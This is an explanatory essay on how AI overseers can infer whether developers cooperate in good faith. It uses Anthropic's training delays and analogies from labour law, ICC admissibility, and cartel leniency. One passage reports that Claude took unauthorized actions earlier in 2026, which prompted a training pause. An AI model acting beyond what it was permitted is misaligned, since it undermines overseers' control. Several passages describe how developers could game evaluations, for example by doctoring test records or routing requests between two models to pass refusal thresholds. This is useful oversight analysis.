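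One of the brief's corporate examples was Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similar. The researchers treated the decision as an instalment cost and as a sign that Anthropic was willing to avoid the rush that ChatGPT set off. Amodei later said that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race, that the world "probably" gained a few months, and that the choice had a clear business cost (Tech Newsday, *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*). The strength of such a signal depends on how much the sender expected it to cost, and in 2022 few people expected a chatbot to become one of the fastest-growing products in history. The decision still counts in Anthropic's favour, but by less than its apparently enormous cost in hindsight would suggest.

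A developer can tie its hands with a public promise, but if it can rewrite that promise, only the audience's reaction holds it to its word. Anthropic's safety policy once committed it to pausing the development of potentially dangerous models. In February 2026 the company softened this commitment, and it will no longer pause if a competitor has released a comparable or better model, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). Anthropic was criticized for the change, as the theory predicts, but it evidently considered the criticism less harmful than falling behind.

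### Anthropic's pretraining delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The announcement came in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that proposed new laws for AI companies. In it, Amodei offered his company's voluntary steps as costly signals, presenting them as "a demonstration of our belief in these principles".

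Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But investors were not alarmed by the delay, and the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

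The rise doesn't prove that the delay cost the company nothing. Executives made the decision before they could know how investors would react, and investors may have been responding to something else in the essay. Rumours about an encryption breakthrough had circulated that weekend, and Amodei's assurance that there had been no incident may have calmed people. But the next company to consider a delay now knows that the market may reward it. As with the volunteered test result, that makes delaying easier for a strategic developer and weaker as evidence of motive.

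Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that models how AI may develop, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reported the estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, added that it was probably slightly too low. The effect is so much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the later run benefits from what they learn.

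This estimate measures how much the world gains, not how much Anthropic loses, and a company could give up a lot of revenue without making anyone much safer. In this case, though, the two are connected. If better methods recover most of the lost time, Anthropic's lead shrinks less than "six weeks" suggests. According to a commenter on the forum LessWrong, safety problems had also slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, and a delay reduces a company's lead less when its rival is delayed too.

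The other steps in the essay were probably greater sacrifices. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards indefinitely, and it was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Unlike the training delay, this wait recurs with every such model. Lifland estimates that keeping it up throughout AI's takeover of AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

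The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe course was to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he revised the 50 to 85. He may be right about the danger, but his objection is about whether the measure is enough, and a company can sincerely believe in one that is far too weak. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and someone who believes that would naturally choose modest delays.

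How much the delay shows about Anthropic's motive depends on whether a strategic company would have done the same, and such a company would have had several reasons to. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had just declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Congress was considering new restrictions. Better security also protects a company's most valuable property from theft, which any shareholder would want.

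There may also have been no real delay. Commenting on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one group of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would expose it. That is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic lied outright, especially now that it is a listed company and a material falsehood could be securities fraud. It is a weaker reason to doubt that Anthropic gave a flattering description of an ordinary gap in its schedule, because employees might not consider that a lie.

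Suppose, for illustration, that a sincere company in Anthropic's position would have announced such a delay 30% of the time and a strategic one 20% of the time. That ratio of 1.5 would raise an overseer's confidence that Anthropic is sincere from 60% to about 69%. An increase of that size seems roughly right, because the delay is some evidence of sincerity but not enough to justify relaxing checks. Evidence that Anthropic had booked the computers for November and then left them idle would raise the ratio, and independent evaluators working inside the company could look for it. An extension in January would also raise it, particularly if a rival had just released a better model. Under the policy Anthropic adopted in February, it no longer promises to wait in those circumstances.

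### Counting one decision several times

An overseer can multiply the likelihood ratios for several acts only if the acts are independent for a given type of developer, meaning that one act makes the next no more likely. The deadline and the volunteered result in the invented example might meet this condition. The training delay, the waiting period and the staff transfers in Amodei's essay do not, because he announced them together in support of the same argument, and a company that had decided to make one such gesture would be quite likely to make the others.

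The error can be large. Suppose the delay, the waiting period, the staff transfers and the essay itself each have a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An overseer that starts at 60% and multiplies all four would reach 88%. If all four came from a single decision to look responsible before Congress met, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the overseer should stop at 69%. The right figure is probably between the two, since moving 100 people off product work is a bigger sacrifice than writing an essay, and a company interested only in appearances might have skipped the transfers.

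Reassuring actions may also share a cause outside the company. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, earlier in 2026, Anthropic responded to those actions by pausing some of its training and moving around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Both steps are reassuring, but the same incidents prompted them, and almost any company would have had to respond. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. A schedule fixed in advance would also be better evidence of motive, because the company could not slow down only when it was convenient.

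News coverage can create the same illusion. Nolan, Lotz and Ortutay reported the delay for different outlets, but all three relayed Amodei's account, so their articles are no better evidence for it than one article would be.

Amodei also makes the broader claim in his essay that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. A long record is better evidence than a single month's announcements because it covers decisions made at different times and under different pressures. But the company should not be the one to choose which decisions are included. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who has followed the company for years, gives a more mixed account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at the expense of its own interests, sometimes doesn't, and is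 sometimes forced to act in ways that outsiders cannot easily see. A forced act has a likelihood ratio of 1, since a strategic company would have had to do the same.

### Whether developers will game the test

Once an overseer announces what it treats as a sign of good faith, strategic developers will start producing that sign. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) divides this problem into how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it stands for, and how perverse incentives change the signal's meaning over time. In the invented example, the likelihood ratio fell from 5 to 1.25 when strategic developers learned to volunteer bad results.

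When strategic developers volunteer 40% of their hidden findings instead of 10%, disclosure becomes weaker evidence of good faith. But the overseer also learns more about the models, which are what could hurt people, and this partly offsets the loss. The benefit depends on the findings being real and important. A developer that confesses to minor faults to distract from a serious one can appear cooperative while giving the overseer little useful information.

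Overseers can also make requests that developers cannot predict. Suppose a developer has 200 test records and has doctored ten of them. If the overseer names in advance the 20 records it will inspect, the developer will make sure those are clean. If the overseer picks 20 at random, it has about a two-in-three chance of drawing at least one doctored record. An honest developer loses almost nothing from random selection. European law partly allows this approach, because the AI Office chooses what to ask for and when. It can announce that it will inspect records at random without revealing which ones, much as tax authorities do. But random selection works only on records the overseer knows about, so a developer could still keep its worst experiments off the list.

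A more ambitious response is to design rules that burden only insincere developers. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann et al., 2026) derives the mathematical conditions under which rules can do something similar for compliance. In its model, a company pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence whose value depends on its test results. The rules succeed if companies that break the requirement can't expect to earn back the fee, while all companies that meet it can expect to earn more than the fee. Noncompliant companies then choose to stay out of the market, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that any of them was at fault.

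They proved that such rules exist only if a technical condition holds and every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. An invented case shows why the mixtures matter. A regulator requires models to refuse at least 60% of dangerous requests about biology and at least 60% of those about hacking. One of a company's models refuses 90% of the biology requests and 40% of the hacking requests, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But if the company sends each request to one of the two at random, it refuses 65% in both subjects and passes without improving either model. The regulator can't just ban that result, because an honest company's single model might also refuse 65% in both.

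Each requirement in this case is enforceable on its own, but problems arise when the regulator combines them into a checklist. The theorem is about compliance, not motive, and it assumes that companies respond rationally to expected profit. Even so, an overseer who lists good-faith behaviours should expect companies to look for the cheapest combination that satisfies the list.

Some forms of cooperation are difficult only for an insincere developer. A developer can let an overseer choose which employees to interview and speak to them without a manager present, or let it read internal messages about a test as well as the final report. A company whose staff would give the same account in private has little to lose by agreeing. But an insincere developer can adapt. If it knows evaluators will read its messages, it can move awkward conversations to the telephone, and within a year or so it will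 have little to lose by sharing the messages. The overseer then has to treat access to messages as weaker evidence of good faith and ask for something else.

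## How courts infer willingness from conduct

Courts and prosecutors have more experience than AI overseers at judging sincerity. For decades they have had to decide whether an employer in pay talks, a government investigating its own officials or a company accused of a crime was really trying or only appeared to be. They usually judge the whole course of behaviour, which lawyers call the *totality of conduct*. They look for *indicia*, observable facts that support a finding but don't prove it on their own.

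### Hard bargaining and surface bargaining

The National Labor Relations Act requires American employers and unions to meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith about pay and conditions, but neither side has to make a concession. An employer that wants no agreement can therefore attend every meeting, reject every proposal and claim to be within its rights. Lawyers call this *surface bargaining*. It looks like *hard bargaining*, in which the employer wants a contract but only on its own terms. Hard bargaining is lawful, so the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that hears these disputes, has to tell the two apart.

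The Fifth Circuit's *National Labor Relations Board v. Herman Sausage Co., Inc* (1960) shows how an employer's conduct can reveal that it is unwilling to reach an agreement. A sausage company told its union that business was poor and that it needed a contract as favourable as its main competitor's. The union eventually offered to accept the competitor's contract as it stood. The company refused, and now wanted to stop paying extra for Saturday work and to stop deducting union dues from wages. It also raised pay unilaterally during the talks. After a strike began, its president led a prayer at the picket line and told the workers that they needed no contract, only the Bible and faith in him.

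The two sides met ten times, and the company apparently conceded some minor points. The appeals court still upheld the finding of bad faith, because a company can use long meetings and small concessions to hide a plan to make the talks fail. The strongest evidence was that the company changed its demand as soon as the union met it. An institute that fixes its computer security to meet a developer's objection can likewise check whether the developer then adds a new condition.

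In the NLRB's *ACL Corporation d/b/a Atlanta Hilton and Tower* (1984), the Board listed seven kinds of conduct that earlier decisions had treated as signs of bad faith:

- delaying tactics
- unreasonable demands
- unilateral changes to matters that the employer must negotiate
- efforts to bypass the union
- sending a negotiator who lacks the authority to agree to anything
- withdrawing from points already agreed
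- arbitrary scheduling of meetings

The Board ruled for the hotel, reversing an administrative law judge who had found that the hotel did not seriously intend to reach common ground. The hotel's negotiator had rejected all the union's proposals "categorically", talked for about 45 minutes about the state of the economy and asked for a one-year extension of the old contract, a request he repeated all summer. In October the hotel offered a rise of 20 cents an hour, starting the following May. The Board found none of the seven signs and noted that the hotel had attended 13 sessions, had accepted a sick-leave proposal in principle and had reached agreement with the same union before.

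The union had also asked to see the hotel's accounts. Under a 1956 Supreme Court decision, *NLRB v. Truitt*, an employer that says it cannot afford a raise may have to prove it. The Board held that the hotel owed no proof because it had said only that it *would* not pay more. The distinction is useful in AI oversight. When a developer says it cannot give evaluators access, rather than that it would prefer not to, it has made a factual claim that can be checked. If it cites a contract with a customer, for example, the overseer should ask to see the contract. But a party can also avoid having to prove anything by wording its refusal carefully. The hotel's negotiator hinted at hard times for most of an hour but never quite said that the hotel was short of money.

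Most of the seven signs have counterparts in AI. A developer might meet with a regulator but send only people who can't promise anything, or reopen the terms of a testing agreement after the evaluators have hired staff to carry it out. Lawful hard bargaining applies only partly to AI. An employer and a union are expected to want different things, and the law lets each press its own interest. A developer can fairly bargain hard over when evaluators arrive or how they protect its secrets, but not over what its test results were.

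Terms that look acceptable one at a time can show bad faith together. In the NLRB's *District Hospital Partners, L.P. d/b/a The George Washington University Hospital* (2024), a hospital spent 14 months pressing for a contract that combined control over nearly all working conditions, a ban on strikes and an end to binding arbitration. The Board reasoned that workers who accepted would have had fewer rights than the law gave them without a contract, so the hospital could not seriously have expected agreement. Suppose a developer offers evaluators early access to a model if they use only its tools, publish nothing without its approval and let it end the arrangement at any time. Evaluators often accept one of these terms. Those who accepted all three might be worse off than if they tested the public version, because then they could at least publish what they found.

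Three years earlier, a different panel of the Board had found the hospital's bargaining lawful on the same record, in a decision the Board later vacated. The facts in the Atlanta Hilton case were also undisputed, and the judge and the Board still reached opposite conclusions. Adjudicators applying a totality test can consider every fact, but they have no rule for how much weight to give each one. An AI overseer that adopts such a test should expect its staff to disagree, and should have them write down their reasons.

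### Acts that need no finding of motive

American labour law avoids this difficulty for some acts. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), a steel fabricator changed its sick leave, brought in automatic pay rises and gave merit rises to 20 of about 50 employees while negotiating with their union over all three. The U.S. Supreme Court held that these changes broke the duty to bargain even without a finding of overall bad faith. An employer that decides a matter alone while it is under negotiation frustrates the talks much as a flat refusal would, even if it sincerely wants a contract. The Court left open the possibility that some circumstances might excuse such a change.

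One of the changes, the automatic pay rises, was also strong evidence of motive because the rises were considerably more generous than anything the company had offered the union. An employer that wanted an agreement would have offered them during bargaining, when they might have persuaded the union to agree.

AI overseers could borrow this approach by announcing which acts will count as non-cooperation whatever the reason. Examples include releasing a model while agreed testing is still under way, replacing the version under test without telling the evaluators, and deleting logs after someone has asked for them. Each defeats the purpose of the test, and the overseer would not have to guess the developer's motive. The list should be short and contain only acts that a sincere developer can easily avoid, because a rule that ignores motive will also apply to honest mistakes.

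### When a state is unwilling to prosecute

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, but only when national courts fail to. Its position resembles an AI overseer's more than the labour board's does, because the state has the evidence and the first chance to investigate, and the outside body steps in if the state's effort is not genuine.

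*Rome Statute Art. 17*, part of the treaty that created the court, gives three grounds for finding a state unwilling:

- The state is acting in order to shield the suspect from criminal responsibility.
- There has been an unjustified delay that is inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice.
- The proceedings are not independent or impartial, and the state is conducting them in a way that is inconsistent with that intent.

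Delay or bias is therefore not enough without a link to what the state is trying to do.

The judges reach these questions only if a state has acted. If no state is investigating, they can take the case without asking why. An AI overseer can likewise act on an omission without asking the reason for it. The Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no tier for loss of control in its recent models. A regulator that confirmed this could demand the missing assessment without first deciding whether anyone had left it out on purpose.

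In 2003 twelve experts advised the first prosecutor of the International Criminal Court on how to recognise an unwilling state. Their paper, *The principle of complementarity in practice*, contains a long list of signs to look for. The table pairs six of them with invented AI examples and with innocent explanations that an overseer would have to rule out.

| Sign of an unwilling state | Counterpart at an AI developer | Possible innocent explanation |
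|---|---|---|
| It knew of the crimes for years and investigated only once the ICC acted | It opens an inquiry into an incident the day after a regulator writes to it | The staff who knew had not told their managers |
| It moves with uncharacteristic haste, perhaps to clear the suspect quickly | It closes in two days a review that normally takes three weeks | The cause was obvious |
| It dismisses or punishes investigators for being diligent | It moves an evaluator to another team after she reports that a model crossed a threshold | It had planned the move before her report |
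| Its inquiry stops at low-ranking people | It blames an engineer and never interviews the executive who set the release date | The engineer really did act alone |
| It brings far less evidence to court than it collected | It gives the regulator a one-page summary of 400 test logs | It will hand over the logs on request |
| It refuses to admit observers | It lets nobody from outside watch its tests | It is protecting secrets and offers supervised visits |

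The experts warned that most of these signs may prove nothing on their own. Of the six, reprisals against diligent staff are probably the best evidence, because a sincere developer has little reason to punish someone for finding a problem. Acting only after an outsider intervenes is weaker evidence, since any organisation may learn of a fault that way. Haste is evidence only if the developer's reviews normally take longer, so an overseer would have to know their usual length.

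The experts also advised against inferring unwillingness from the outcome of a trial, such as the acquittal of an obviously guilty person, and recommended looking at how the state had conducted it. An overseer should likewise be slow to conclude that a developer's tests were a sham just because the model later caused harm. The experts observed, too, that one branch of a government can be willing and another not, and that an unwilling branch can prevent a willing one from acting. Similarly, a developer's safety team may want to investigate an incident properly but fail because executives won't give it the logs.

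### The Al-Senussi case

Abdullah Al-Senussi was the intelligence chief of Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan ruler overthrown in 2011. The ICC issued a warrant for Al-Senussi over attacks on demonstrators that year, but Libya's new authorities took custody of him in 2012 and wanted to try him themselves. His lawyers argued that Libya was unwilling to give him genuine justice. They at first feared a rushed sham trial, but by 2013 they were complaining that the case was taking too long and that he still had no lawyer in Libya.

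The ICC (2013) found no sign of unwillingness in Libya's conduct. The alleged crimes covered many years and the whole country, so the judges did not think it was unjustified to take less than 18 months from starting the investigation to referring the case to the next stage. Libyan investigators had interviewed witnesses, followed several lines of inquiry and asked about facts that might help the suspect. The judges attributed the suspect's lack of a lawyer mainly to the dangerous security situation, and saw no indication that Libya meant it to defeat justice.

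In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Abdullah Al-Senussi* (2014), the appeal judges agreed that Article 17 is mainly concerned with sham proceedings that let a suspect evade justice. Violations of a suspect's rights can show that a state is unwilling only if they are so egregious that the proceedings can no longer provide any genuine form of justice.

Under this interpretation, judges consider whether a state is protecting the suspect, and Libya's new rulers had strong reasons to punish Al-Senussi, Gaddafi's intelligence chief. Human Rights Watch objected in *Libya* (2014) that the ruling came when the country's judicial system had nearly broken down, and that the trial raised serious due process concerns. In 2015 a court in Tripoli sentenced Al-Senussi to death, and the United Nations human rights office criticised the trial as unfair. The judges had been right that Libya was not shielding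 him, but their finding was little evidence that he would get a fair trial. Similarly, an overseer may correctly conclude that a developer is not hiding anything and still have no reason to believe that its tests are good.

The same court had reached a different result for Gaddafi's son, Saif al-Islam. Libya had submitted little evidence from its investigation of him, and the central government could not get him from the militia that held him. The judges found Libya unable to carry out the case, so they did not have to accuse it of bad faith. AI overseers will often have the same option. If a developer's logs are not enough to support a claim, a regulator has grounds to demand more testing without accusing anyone of lying.

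Other critics think the ICC defers to states too little. Newton (2021), in *Absolutist Admissibility at the ICC*, argues that the prosecutor overrides good-faith national investigations, especially when the court is deciding whether to open its own investigation. At that stage, he writes, judges accept general assertions that national efforts fall short without examining how they fell short. They may also infer that a state has done nothing if it did not investigate the particular person the prosecutor has in mind. Newton thinks states should have to make a genuine effort but not produce a particular result.

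Newton's criticism is compatible with that of Human Rights Watch because the two concern different stages. In Al-Senussi the judges examined a national investigation closely and deferred to it. Newton objects that the court can avoid such an examination by classifying an investigation as inaction. AI overseers could make the same mistake. Suppose a regulator's template calls for one kind of cyberattack test and a developer has run a different but equally demanding one. If the regulator records "no test", it treats a difference in method as a failure to act and never assesses whether the developer's test was sound.

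### Lake Lanoux and the duty to consult

Lake Lanoux is in the French Pyrenees, and its water flows into a river that crosses into Spain. In the 1950s France planned to divert the water through a power station and return an equal amount to the river before it reached Spanish users. Spain argued that an 1866 treaty required France to get its agreement first. An arbitration tribunal ruled for France in 1957. It held that France had to consult Spain, negotiate in good faith and take Spanish interests into account, but that Spain had no veto.

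The tribunal also said that a state can violate such a duty, for example, by breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, disregarding agreed procedures or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. It found none of these in France's conduct. The list overlaps with the labour board's, although the two bodies handled very different disputes.

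An AI institute that tests models by agreement with developers is in much the same position as Spain. If it advises a developer to postpone a release and the developer goes ahead, that decision alone does not show bad faith. The institute should look at what the developer did between the advice and the release. The developer has consulted the institute if it answered the concerns in writing and changed one of its safeguards, but not if it announced the release date before reading the advice. A regulator with the power to block a release doesn't need this distinction, because its advice is binding.

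Spain had also feared that the works would allow France to cut off the water later. The tribunal answered that bad faith is not presumed, so the ability to break a promise is not evidence that anyone will break it. That was easier to accept for a river than it would be for an AI model, because Spain could measure the flow at the border and would soon have noticed a shortage. If a developer promises not to use a model inside the company without certain safeguards, an outsider may have no way to notice a breach. The principle still holds, but an overseer that accepts it should also ask for something it can measure.

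### Credit for companies that cooperate

Prosecutors can reward a company for cooperating, so they have had to define what earns the reward. Under a policy that the US Justice Department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports its own misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem promptly, unless there are aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its illegal profits. It must report reasonably promptly, and before an investigation or an imminent threat of exposure. If an employee complains both inside the company and to the department, the company can still qualify by reporting within 120 days of the internal complaint.

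Full cooperation under this policy requires a company to disclose all relevant facts that are not legally privileged, including who was involved and where each fact came from, without waiting for prosecutors to ask. The company must also preserve documents, make employees available for interviews and point prosecutors to evidence it does not hold. An overseer of AI developers would gain a lot from a similar duty, because it would no longer need to know what to ask for.

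Prosecutors applied these standards to Ericsson, a Swedish telecoms company that agreed in 2019 to pay more than $1 billion to settle American bribery cases. They gave it only partial credit because it had not disclosed allegations about two relevant matters, had produced some material late and had not adequately disciplined some executives. The settlement required Ericsson to keep cooperating. In 2023 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay another $206 million after prosecutors concluded that it had broken the agreement by failing to disclose everything it should have. The credit depended on later conduct, so it was risky to cooperate only until the settlement was signed.

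The European Commission runs a similar scheme for cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices or divide up markets. Under its 2006 leniency notice, the first company to reveal a cartel can escape a fine entirely. Later applicants whose evidence adds significant value can have their fines reduced, by 30–50% for the first of these, 20–30% for the second and up to 20% for the others. Applicants must cooperate genuinely, fully, continuously and quickly. They must answer questions promptly, make staff available, preserve evidence and keep the application secret until the Commission issues its formal charges, unless it agrees otherwise.

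Deltafina, an Italian tobacco processor, lost its immunity under an earlier version of the notice. It had reported a cartel and received conditional immunity in 2002. Before the Commission could carry out surprise inspections, Deltafina told its competitors about the application at a meeting, which gave them a chance to prepare. The Commission fined Deltafina €30 million even though it had supplied real evidence, and the EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2014.

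Cartel leniency programs work partly because several companies know the same secret and each fears that another will report it first. An AI developer is usually the only company that knows about a hidden fault in its model, so no other company is likely to report it, but its employees might. Whistleblower protections like those in California's SB 53 therefore protect individuals and also encourage developers to disclose faults, because a developer that expects its staff to report a fault has a reason to report it first.

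Companies do not lose cooperation credit in the United States by asserting legal privilege, the right to keep communications with their lawyers confidential. Justice Department guidance from 2003 allowed prosecutors to consider whether a company had waived this right. Business groups and lawyers objected that companies facing indictment could hardly refuse, and in 2008 the department changed its guidance so that credit depends on disclosing facts. The EU's leniency notice does not require a waiver either, although EU competition law protects only communications with independent lawyers, not in-house ones.

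There are good reasons for this rule. If employees expect prosecutors to read what they tell the company's lawyers, they will say less, and the company may never find out what went wrong. Asserting privilege is also poor evidence of guilt, because almost every well-advised company does it, whether sincere or strategic, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

Legal privilege covers communications, not the facts they discuss. A developer can withhold its lawyer's memo on whether a model crossed a danger threshold, but it can't claim privilege over the model's scores just because someone copied a lawyer into the email. If a developer starts running its most worrying tests through its legal department, an overseer should leave the legal advice confidential and ask for the data.

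### Who has to prove what

These bodies place the *burden of proof*, the duty to produce convincing evidence or lose the point, on different parties.

| Setting | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|
| US labour law | The labour board's general counsel, who must show that the employer broke its duty |
| ICC | The experts of 2003 proposed that the prosecutor should have to show that a state's proceedings are not genuine. In Al-Senussi, the judges placed the burden on the state |
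| Lake Lanoux | The state that alleges bad faith |
| US cooperation credit | The company that wants the credit |

The labour board and the Lake Lanoux tribunal required accusers to prove their accusations. Companies that want cooperation credit are asking for a benefit, so they have to show they have earned it. Al-Senussi is harder to classify, because Libya was asking to keep a case and its opponents were accusing it of bad faith. The ICC's pre-trial judges compromised by requiring Libya to substantiate its claim and anyone who made a factual allegation to support it. They considered a debate about Libya's willingness meaningful only once there were doubts about it.

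AI overseers can divide their decisions in the same way. Lighter checks are a benefit, so a developer that wants them should have to show why it deserves them. But if an overseer wants to fine a developer for misleading it, the overseer is making an accusation and should have to prove it.

Sometimes the accuser cannot get the evidence. The ICC experts cited *Bleier v. Uruguay*, a case about a man who disappeared after his arrest. The UN's Human Rights Committee ruled that the burden of proof could not rest on the complainant alone, because often only the state has the relevant information. The committee could treat allegations as substantiated if the complainant supported them with substantial witness testimony and the state offered no satisfactory answer. The European Court of Human Rights similarly requires authorities to explain deaths and injuries in custody convincingly. The state's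 greater access to evidence does not by itself prove an accusation. The complainant in *Bleier* had brought testimony, and in the custody cases there was an injury or a death to explain.

A court can go further and draw an *adverse inference*, treating withheld evidence as probably unfavourable to whoever withheld it. The experts thought the prosecutor should argue for such inferences when a state party refused to provide information about its proceedings or admit trial monitors. They hoped the rule would encourage cooperation, but accepted that the prosecutor might still need other evidence. They also recognised that a state could have a sound reason for a closed trial, such as security, but thought it should at least give the reason and provide some information.

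The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, was cautious about both ideas in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The judges would not shift the burden of proof to Albania just because it controlled those waters, but they let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because it could not collect direct proof there. Britain refused to produce certain naval orders, citing secrecy, and the judges declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal that the events did not support.

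The difference between a burden of proof and an adverse inference matters when a developer refuses to hand over the results of a bioweapons test. If the developer has the burden of showing that its model deserves light checks, it has not met that burden, and the overseer can impose heavier checks without guessing the results. If the overseer wants to fine the developer for concealing a *dangerous* result, it needs an adverse inference, and a bare refusal is not enough to support one. Such an inference can be wrong. Anyone who drew one from Iraq's poor declarations, for example, would have wrongly concluded that the country had large stocks of weapons.

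An overseer should draw an adverse inference only if it asked for something specific that the developer has or ought to have, the developer gave no good reason for withholding it, and other evidence supports the inference. A vague request like "everything relevant to safety" doesn't meet that standard, because even an honest developer could miss something.

### What AI overseers lack

The labour board can subpoena documents and question witnesses under oath, including the union negotiators who attended every meeting. American prosecutors can use grand juries and search warrants, and the European Commission can inspect a suspected cartel member's offices without warning. These powers also encourage companies to volunteer information, because a company is more likely to confess if it thinks investigators may find the evidence anyway.

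Among AI overseers, the AI Office comes closest to having such powers, and California's Attorney General could obtain documents and testimony in a lawsuit. Testing institutes and independent evaluators have no comparable powers and rarely see the meetings where a developer decides what to tell them. They can observe how the developer treats them, such as whether it keeps appointments and honours agreed terms, but they see little of how it handles its own evidence.

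The ICC's prosecutor has a similar weakness before a formal investigation begins, when states do not yet have to cooperate. The ICC experts suggested politely reminding states that the prosecutor might have to draw reasonable inferences if they withheld information. Independent evaluators could similarly publish a list of what they asked for and what they received, so that readers could draw their own conclusions without the evaluators having to accuse anyone.

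The experts also proposed that the prosecutor match scrutiny to a state's conduct, relying on public sources and periodic checks when the state was open and cooperative, and starting to gather evidence independently when warning signs appeared. The US aviation regulator likewise considers an airline's willingness to comply when it responds to a violation. This approach would suit an AI Office with about 40 staff, but the office would have to carry out the periodic checks, because a strategic developer will try to look cooperative.

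However, the experts warned that the prosecutor's staff might find it difficult to criticise a state's proceedings after giving the state too much advice and help. Private evaluators have a more serious version of this problem because, unlike a labour judge hearing cases against an employer, they need the developer's permission to return, and a developer that dislikes their conclusions can refuse it.

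Courts can also take years to reach a decision. The George Washington University Hospital withdrew from bargaining in 2018, and the Board's final ruling came in 2024. Even the fairly quick Al-Senussi litigation lasted almost 16 months from Libya's application to the appeal judgment. A developer may release several models in that time. An overseer usually has to form its view before a release, with little evidence, and should be more willing than a court to revise it.

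The parties in all these cases could answer the accusation against them. A developer may never learn that an evaluator doubts its good faith, and so may never get to explain a late document or a sudden change of staff. Overseers need no new legal power to give the developer that chance. They can describe the suspicion to the developer in writing, set a deadline for the reply and keep both documents on file.

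## Delay: when slowness is a tactic

Overseers can easily notice when a developer is late, but the developer can easily explain it away because sincere companies are late too. *Tactical delay* is slowness that benefits a developer by keeping the overseer from learning something until after a decision that the information could have changed. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its new model can break into company networks. It releases the model on 20 March and tells the regulator on 25 March. The regulator gets a full and accurate account, but too late to ask the developer to postpone the release.

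A late answer can keep the overseer uninformed by accident, so delay is a tactic only if the developer is slow for that purpose. One test is whether the developer would be just as slow if the overseer already knew the answer. A company short of staff would be, but a company that was stalling would have nothing to gain from the delay.

### Innocent causes

A company may be slow because it lacks the staff to answer, though this excuse is weaker for a rich company. When Google was late with a safety report in 2025, the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft, asked in TIME how much of Google's huge investment in AI went to public safety and how much to computing power.

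Legal review also slows honest companies, since the EU can fine them for a misleading answer. A developer can say when its lawyers received a document and when they finished reviewing it, without revealing their advice.

Security precautions take time as well. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators with deep access learn how to get around a model's safety filters, knowledge that would help an attacker if it leaked. The paper says that measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms, can probably contain this risk. A developer that cites security should therefore be able to name the measure it is still setting up.

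Sometimes a vague request causes the delay. An official who asks for "material on autonomy" should expect to wait while the developer works out what that means.

### A three-step test

The International Criminal Court's treaty counts delay against a state only if it is unjustified and inconsistent with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. The experts who advised the ICC's prosecutor in 2003 turned this into three steps, which an AI overseer can adapt:

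1. **Compare the delay with a baseline.** The best baseline is the developer's own speed on requests of similar difficulty. Other developers' speed is a rougher guide.
2. **Ask for the justification.** A reason is more convincing if the developer gave it before the deadline passed and if someone can check it.
3. **Ask whether the delay fits an intention to inform.** A developer that wants the overseer to know will send what it has and say when the rest is coming. It can also hold back the model until the safety work is ready.

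Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). The delay set the developer back and gave overseers more time.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

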